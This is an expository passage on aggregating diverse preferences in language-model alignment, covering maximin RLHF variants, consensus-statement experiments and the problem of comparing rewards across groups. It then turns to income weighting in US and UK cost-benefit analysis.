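4. It works out the average reward that each group's model gives to the language model's current answers, and trains the language model to raise the lowest one. There is the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. This step repeats, because a different group may now have the lowest reward.

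In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced ones that were positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following instructions that gave two groups different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every rater to the correct group, though real people are unlikely to divide so neatly.

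The researchers also fitted a single reward model to different mixtures of the two groups. With equal groups, it predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. With a ten-to-one mixture, it predicted 71.6 percent for the majority and 42.0 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Average accuracy, counting the two groups equally, fell from 68.6 to 56.8 percent. If the majority counted ten times as much, the average would be 68.9 percent and would not reveal the low accuracy for the minority.

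The next table shows each trained model's win rate (%) against the original Tulu model, with GPT-4 as the judge. It covers three pairs of groups, and the second figure in each cell is for the group that became the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
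| One reward, groups 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| One reward, groups 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the win rate of the second group, the minority, by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model trained at 10:1, apparently without lowering the majority's. However, its reward models seem to have been trained on evenly split raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains 8 points in the first pair and only 2 or 3 in the others, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts. Moving the single reward model from 10:1 to 1:1 raised that group's win rate by 7 or 8 points without any maximin rule, so much of the improvement came from changing how the groups were weighted, as with Group DRO on images.

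### When the worst-off group is small

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward to that group's choices alone, so its estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) try to fix this in *SharedRep-RLHF* by learning common features from everyone's choices. Each group then needs only enough data to estimate how much it values each feature.

The comparison of the two methods used film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths task, the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted elaborate explanations. Both groups also cared somewhat about correct answers. The table gives the minority's average score.

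| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so having to estimate the rewards lowered both methods' scores a lot. Sharing features helped most when the minority was tiny. On maths, a minority with at least 15 percent of the data did better with a reward model of its own.

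*MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin-RLHF requires several reward models and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable. It proposes mixing preferences after training instead, which needs less computation.

### Worst-group training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. (The method shares the initials GRPO with group relative policy optimization, a different and widely used training algorithm.)

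For each comparison, h is how much training has raised the log probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(βh), where β is a setting, and it falls as h rises. The method minimizes the largest group average of this loss. It updates the groups' weights as Group DRO does and corrects for differences in group size.

The prompt also includes the user's group, so the model can learn to give Japanese and Nigerian users different answers to the same question. The groups therefore compete only for influence over the parameters they share, whereas MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to answer everybody in the same way.

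In tests with artificial data, weighting groups equally closed much of the gap when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, equal weighting changed nothing, and the worst-group method did better.

The test with real opinions used a small model, Gemma-2B, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, a version of the method with a squared loss lowered the worst country's loss, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. Training put extra weight on the second and fifth groups. If the groups follow the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt and Japan, so the countries where the model did worst were not the ones with the least data. Egypt had 570 questions and Japan had 712, while China had 309.

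For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one. If 40 percent of Egyptians chose one option and 35 percent another, the training data recorded only the first as Egypt's view. The method is maximin between countries, but it gives no weight to people who disagree with the largest group in their own country.

The loss also measures how predictable a group's choices are, which is different from how well the model serves its members. No model can bring the average loss below 0.69 for a group that splits evenly on every comparison, but the loss can fall to 0.20 for a group in which 95 percent agree on each. Worst-group training can therefore keep favouring a group only because its members disagree with each other. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the worst-case objective may be too conservative, and describe a version that trades it off against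 the average.

### Consensus statements

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested welfare functions on real people who had to share one output. They trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, to write statements that a small group would endorse on questions such as whether to lower speed limits.

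In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part, divided into 746 groups. Each person wrote a short opinion. The model drafted 16 statements from the group's opinions, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. A welfare function then combined the predictions to select a statement, which the participants rated from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality.

The welfare function was

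W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)),

where uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement. This is the power mean with p = 1 − α, so raising α from 0 moves it from the utilitarian average through Nash welfare toward maximin, which Bakker and colleagues call Rawlsian. Suppose three people would rate one draft 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average (5.33 against 4.67), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.64 against 4.61) and the higher minimum.

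People preferred statements chosen by the utilitarian rule to statements from models that had only received instructions. About 65 percent of the time, they also preferred the best model statement to the best opinion from another group member. In 40.8 percent of cases where a question had divided a group, the model found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person agreed about half a point less than the people whose opinions were included, so the statements reflected the particular group.

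The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared statements selected by the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules, and no rule had an advantage on its own measure. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance was that the utilitarian statements did better than the maximin ones on the maximin measure.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenter, which left little for the other rules to improve. Prediction error probably contributed too. A minimum depends on one person's predicted score, so a mistake about that person can determine the choice, while errors partly cancel in an average. The result doesn't show that welfare functions never matter, because the rules could choose only among 16 drafts from the same model, and half the questions in the main test hadn't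 divided the group to begin with.

### What the three objectives need

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the utilitarian, Nash and maximin objectives mathematically. All three need comparisons labelled with the party that made them, either a person or a group with lasting preferences. The method estimates a reward for each party, then evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. This discourages choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

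In one example, half the population gets rewards of 1, ½ and 0 from answers A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons can't distinguish the three answers. With a separate reward for each group, Nash welfare and maximin both choose B over A or C, while a utilitarian is indifferent. But each group's reward is an average over prompts, and giving A on half of the prompts and C on the rest also gives both groups an average of ½. Neither rule therefore prefers always giving B to splitting the prompts between A and C.

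Zhong and colleagues prove the same error bound for all three objectives. Mukherjee and colleagues find that maximin may need extra data to identify the worst-off group, and their bound grows steeply as the groups become more alike. The results are compatible because when two groups are almost equally badly off, it takes a lot of data to tell which is worse off, but mistaking one for the other does little harm.

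In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues compared their Nash method with a single pooled reward. The pooled-reward policy stayed well short of the best Nash welfare no matter how much data they added, even when every party had equal weight. The Nash policy also scored higher on the utilitarian and maximin measures.

Leximin needs the same labelled comparisons as maximin, plus reliable estimates for the second-worst-off party and each party above it. But labelled comparisons alone don't supply the common units, zeros or levels that all these rules rely on.

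### Whose reward is lowest?

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model leaves that model's predictions unchanged. But the addition can change which group has the lowest reward.

Suppose Ana's group gets fitted rewards of 2 for answer X and 0 for answer Y, and Ben's group gets 0 for X and 1 for Y. The table shows how often a maximin policy would give answer X after different adjustments. The figures exclude the penalty for moving away from the original model.

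| Adjustment | Ana's group (X, Y) | Ben's group (X, Y) | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 33% |
| Add 1 to Ana's group | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 0% |
| Add 2 to Ben's group | 2, 0 | 2, 3 | 100% |
| Subtract each group's best reward | 0, −2 | −1, 0 | 67% |
| Scale each group from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% |
| Subtract the original model's average (X half the time) | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 50% |

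Every row predicts the same preferred answer for each group, and all but the fifth predict the same choice probabilities. Yet the maximin policy ranges from never giving X to always giving it. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm compares the rewards as fitted. Their theorem about the trained model instead measures each group's shortfall from its own best model, which corresponds to the fourth row. The worst-off group can therefore differ between the two measures.

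Adding a constant to a person's rewards doesn't change the utilitarian choice of X, but tripling Ben's rewards would switch it to Y. Aouad and colleagues note that, when utilities are linear, rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change which policies RLHF can produce for that person alone. The scale matters only when developers combine different people's utilities.

Nash welfare has the opposite weakness. Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to everybody's reward to keep it positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. With the rewards in the first row, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare chooses X half the time. Adding 1 to every reward raises this to 75 percent, and adding 2 raises it to 100 percent, which is the utilitarian choice.

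The missing zero may also help explain the result of the consensus experiment. Bakker and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that agreement scores were comparable between people. But they trained the reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, so the training data don't determine whether one person's scores should be higher overall than another's. If the model scores someone too high or too low overall, that can change who seems to be the strongest dissenter, but not how the average ranks the statements.

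Developers can choose the zero deliberately, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original model, as Chakraborty and colleagues' win rates do. This zero is easy to interpret, but it protects the status quo. In the last row of the table, any change from the original model hurts one of the groups, so maximin leaves the policy as it was. If the original model had given X 90 percent of the time, maximin would keep it at 90 percent, even if that figure came from biased training data.

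Scaling each group's rewards from 0 to 1 avoids this, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. Developers could also ask people to rate answers against descriptions such as "unusable" and "good enough". Those ratings would still need interpretation, but they contain information about levels that comparisons leave out.

### Groups that no one joined

The raters in MaxMin-RLHF don't choose their groups and may never learn that the groups exist. If the developers specify two groups when there are three, the algorithm assigns the smallest group to whichever reward model fits it least badly. Members of that group can then be served very badly without ever counting as the worst-off group.

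Unlike grouping people by nationality or age, grouping them by the answers they prefer needs no personal data and can follow the disagreements that affect their choices. But a shared taste in answers doesn't give people a common claim to extra help, so someone would still have to look at who is in each group before deciding that it deserved priority.

Maximin also ignores group size. Suppose 990 people get a reward of 1 from civil answers and 0.2 from hostile ones, while 10 people get 0 from civil answers and 0.3 from hostile ones. A maximin policy gives hostile answers 91 percent of the time. Compared with always giving civil answers, this raises the reward of 1 percent of the population from 0 to 0.27 and lowers the average reward from 0.99 to 0.27.

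Nash welfare protects the majority better, but only if every person has equal weight. About 1 percent of answers are then hostile. If the two groups have equal weight instead, as the parties do in Zhong and colleagues' formulas, the share is 62.5 percent.

Developers could refuse to count a wish for hostility, or require a minimum group size. A minimum size is risky because it could also exclude ten blind users who can't read answers laid out as tables. If the numbers are the same, the welfare formula gives the same result for both groups, so developers have to look at what people want and why.

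### Personalization

If a model can give Ana's group X and Ben's group Y, nobody has to compare their rewards. Ramesh and colleagues' model does this based on the group's name in the prompt. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a model's choices to user-defined attributes by retrieving relevant examples when the model is in use, so it needs no new training for each set of attributes.

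When users prefer different tones, lengths or levels of detail, personalization is usually better than any welfare function, since a compromise would give each group something it likes less. Personalization requires information about each user, and the model may guess wrong about people who have shared little. A company must still make some choices for everyone, such as how much to spend on improving the model for each group and which requests to refuse regardless of who makes them.

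Personalization can't help when the same output affects several people. A group that wants a joint statement needs one text, and so does a town that asks a model to draft its parking rules. Tailoring an eviction letter to the landlord who asks for it doesn't help the tenant.

These cases still need a rule for combining people's interests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists 18 open problems, on subjects that include combining diverse preferences. Until there is an agreed way to compare rewards across people, a developer who announces a maximin objective should also publish the zero and unit of each person's reward scale, because changing either can change the model as much as replacing maximin with a sum.

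## Income weights in US cost–benefit analysis

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, gave federal agencies a formula for comparing how much a dollar is worth to people with different incomes. Economists and business groups argued over the formula, and the next administration withdrew it in 2025.

### Adding up what people would pay

In ordinary cost–benefit analysis, officials estimate the most each person would pay for a policy's benefits and subtract what the policy costs that person. They add the results for everyone, and the policy passes if the total is positive. Economists usually call this an unweighted sum.

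Suppose the median income is $80,000, Ben earns $40,000 and Ana earns $160,000. A new road would benefit them equally. A dollar matters less to Ana, so she would pay more for the same benefit. If a dollar is worth seven times as much to Ben as to Ana, and he would pay $100 for the road, she would pay $700. Adding up these amounts gives Ana's benefit seven times as much weight as Ben's, even though the two are equal.

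The plain sum is utilitarian only if an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) explains that every such total uses weights, and that the traditional total treats a dollar as equally valuable to each person. It therefore calls the word "unweighted" inaccurate.

### Deriving the income weight

Let u′(y) be the well-being that one more dollar brings to someone with income y. A small gain of b dollars then raises that person's well-being by b × u′(y). Economists often assume that

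u′(y) = y^(−ε),

where ε (epsilon) sets how fast a dollar loses value as income rises. When income goes up by 1 percent, the value of a dollar falls by about ε percent. Dividing by the value of a dollar at the median income m gives the weight:

u′(y) / u′(m) = (m / y)^ε.

When ε = 0, every weight is 1, as in the traditional method. The table shows the weights for other values of ε, including the 1.4 that OMB chose.

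| Income | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4.00 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 8.00 |
| Half the median (Ben) | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| Twice the median (Ana) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Four times the median | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Suppose a regulation is worth $60 to each of 10,000 households like Ben's and costs each of 10,000 households like Ana's $100. Under the traditional method, the gains total $600,000 and the losses $1,000,000, so the regulation fails by $400,000. With ε = 1.4, the gains count as about $1.58 million and the losses as about $0.38 million, so it passes by $1.2 million. It would pass at any ε above about 0.37.

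These weights only convert dollars into well-being, so a utilitarian can accept them. A prioritarian would multiply them by a second weight to give priority to the worse off. If the second weight were (m/y)^0.5, the combined exponent would be 1.9, and Ben's dollar would count 3.73 times as much as the median person's instead of 2.64 times. OMB justified its weights only on the grounds that an extra dollar adds less to well-being as income rises, which is the utilitarian reason.

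### What Circular A-4 allowed

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to agencies on how to analyze regulations. Under the April 2023 draft, agencies could weight costs and benefits by income. They could present the weighted total as their main estimate or as a supplement, but they also had to show the traditional, unweighted total. They would calculate a group's weight by comparing its median income with the national median.

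Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version, published that November, kept the recommendations on weighting. On the same day, OMB issued a companion circular for spending programs, A-94, titled *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023). It contains the same formula, with 1.4 as the default and income measured after taxes and government transfers.

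OMB based the figure of 1.4 on a survey of empirical studies. It called 1.4 a reasonable estimate, assumed that ε is the same at every income, and said it might revise the number as research improved.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked OMB to withdraw the whole draft and make only objective, technical updates with support from both parties. Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University and one of OMB's official peer reviewers, was happy for agencies to report who gains and who loses, but recommended abandoning the weights. Other critics argued that there is no scientific basis for comparing what a dollar is worth to different people.

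That last criticism also applies to the traditional total, which compares people by treating their dollars as equal. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the revision, said in its comment that the older method's neglect of the falling value of money as income rises was a "clear empirical flaw". On that view, weighting corrects a factual error more than it expresses a political preference.

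The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023) also defended the weights in its comment, citing a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food stamps. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in cuts only as a transfer from recipients to the government. In a traditional, unweighted total, a family's $100 loss and the government's $100 saving cancel out.

How much weights change this depends on who receives the money the government saves. If the family has a quarter of the median income, its $100 loss counts as $696. The saving counts as $100 if it goes to people with the median income, and as $696 if it goes to equally poor families. OMB conceded in the draft that analysts often can't tell how the government will use such money, and that the weighted total is most useful when these transfers are small. The formula is therefore hard to apply to the food stamp case, even though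 the case is a good example of what the traditional total hides.

### The withdrawal in 2025

According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. President Trump took office that month and revoked the Biden order under which OMB had revised the circular (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). On January 31, a month after the revision began to apply to most final rules, Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 circular, which calls for agencies to describe distributional effects separately from the total.

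The companion circular, A-94, lasted a little longer. OMB's director revoked it on April 8, 2025, and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

The executive order's aim was to cut regulation, and no new finding about ε prompted it. Supporters of income weights have continued to defend them. In November 2025 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which had cited the food stamp cuts, published a longer defense. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains how to compute the weights and deal with biases in the basic method.

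### Britain's Green Book

The UK government still uses almost the same formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, calculates the weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power 1.3. Officials first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same income.

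Weighting is optional in Britain too, and officials who use it must also show the unweighted figures. The Treasury tells them not to choose projects by the benefit–cost ratio alone. Ministers are supposed to consider that ratio together with effects that cannot be given a monetary value, the risks, and the distribution of gains and losses. A weighted total is therefore less decisive than the formula might suggest.

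The Treasury is inconsistent about ε. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound should do them less good, which is one reason to count future benefits for less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets ε at 1.0 for this purpose, instead of the 1.3 used to compare people alive today. The standard discount rate is 3.5 percent a year, and the rate for health, which leaves out the effect of rising wealth, is 1.5 percent. Rising wealth therefore accounts for 2 points at ε = 1.0. At 1.3 it would account for 2.6, making the standard rate 4.1 percent. It is hard to see why the value of a pound should fall faster with income among people alive today than between them and their richer successors.

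### Should taxes do the redistributing?

With ε = 1.4, a regulation that costs Ana $100 and gives Ben $15 still passes, despite the net loss of $85, because his gain counts as $39.60 and her loss as $37.90.

A tax could leave both Ana and Ben better off than the regulation would. In the 2023 version of A-94, OMB put the cost to society of raising a dollar in tax at about $1.25, since taxes discourage some work and investment. The government could therefore raise $20 from Ana, at a total cost to her of $25, and give the $20 to Ben.

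In 1994, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the general argument that governments should choose efficient legal rules and leave redistribution to taxes and transfers. They reasoned that a rule favoring people with low incomes makes it less worthwhile to earn more, just as an income tax does. Unlike the tax, the rule also distorts the activity it governs, such as how carefully firms handle chemicals.

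*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* raises a similar worry about efficiency for property losses. Suppose a flood barrier can protect either $10 million of houses whose owners have Ana's income or $1.5 million of houses whose owners have Ben's. Under OMB's weights, protecting the cheaper houses is worth $3.96 million and protecting the expensive ones is worth $3.79 million, so the barrier would protect the cheaper houses. Protecting the expensive houses and compensating the owners of the cheaper ones would leave everyone richer, provided the compensation was actually paid.

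Defenders of weights, including the legal scholar Matthew Adler, reply that often nobody redistributes the money through taxes. An environmental agency can't levy an income tax, and if Congress won't change the tax code, the agency can only choose between the regulation and no regulation. The traditional method also approves a rule that costs Ben $60 and gains Ana $100 because she could compensate him, even if she never does and he ends up $60 worse off.

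Opponents can reasonably argue that Congress has already decided how much to redistribute, and that agencies have no business redistributing more. That argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't make the traditional total a measure of well-being. An agency could respect it by publishing weighted figures for information while basing its decision on something else. The $15 regulation does show that a positive weighted total isn't enough. The agency should also ask whether a cheaper way to help the same people is politically available.

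### How solid is the exponent?

Critics also complain that the weights look more precise than they are. The UK Treasury's discounting guidance lists an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.0 from the 2003 Green Book, an estimate of 1.3 from 2008 and a pooled estimate of 1.5 from 2018. Raising the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.5 doubles the weight on someone with a quarter of the median income, from 4 to 8.

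Estimates of ε disagree partly because they measure different things. Researchers have based them on surveys of life satisfaction, insurance purchases and how steeply governments tax higher incomes. Insurance purchases reflect attitudes to risk, which was one of the complaints against Harsanyi's utilities. Tax schedules reflect what legislators thought fair or could get passed, so an estimate based on them may already contain some priority for the poor. A utilitarian who used that estimate could be treating a moral judgment as a fact about how much people benefit from extra money.

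The formula also loses accuracy when officials apply it to groups. For example, if three households have a fifth, a half and four fifths of the median income, the group's median income gives a weight of 2.64, but the average of the three separate weights is 4.51. If each household gains the same amount, using the group's median understates the weighted gain by about 40 percent.

These are good reasons to show results for several values of ε, but they don't justify preferring the traditional total, which uses an ε of 0, far below any value the Treasury lists. For many policies the choice within the range won't matter, as with the regulation that passed at any ε above 0.37. The regulation that gives Ben $15 is a borderline case, since it passes at the American value of 1.4 but fails at the British value of 1.3. A more practical worry is that the 2023 circular let each agency decide, rule by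 rule, whether to make the weighted total its headline figure, so an agency keen to regulate could use weights only when they helped its case.

### The same value for every life

Long before 2023, American agencies were implicitly weighting by income when they valued reductions in the risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $120 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. OMB reported in its draft that agencies used central estimates of $10 million to $12 million in 2022, with no adjustment for the income of the people at risk.

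Poor people can't afford to pay as much for safety as rich people, so using the same figure for everyone values poor people's safety at more than they would pay. OMB described this as a form of income weighting already in the traditional method, and told agencies not to add a second weight. The built-in weight equals the explicit income weight if willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income raised to the power ε.

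The paper on OMB's social welfare function disputes that match and warns that weights based on current evidence would protect people unequally. Suppose willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income to the power 0.7. Full weighting with ε = 1.4 would then count a risk of death to someone with a quarter of the median income 2.6 times as much as the same risk to someone with the median income. Taken literally, this means a poorer person loses more well-being by dying, which is hard to believe if everyone has the same utility function. More likely, 1.4 is too high or the studies mismeasure the value of safety.

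OMB noted that the 2003 circular, which Trump reinstated, had implicitly endorsed a single value of safety for everyone. This in effect weights the benefits of safety by income, but the circular doesn't weight the costs. A regulation that makes each person pay $100 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death would therefore pass, because the official benefit is $120. On OMB's assumptions, someone with a quarter of the median income would pay only about $17 for that reduction, so the regulation leaves that person worse off. If costs were weighted too, that person's $100 would count as $696, and the analysis would show the harm.
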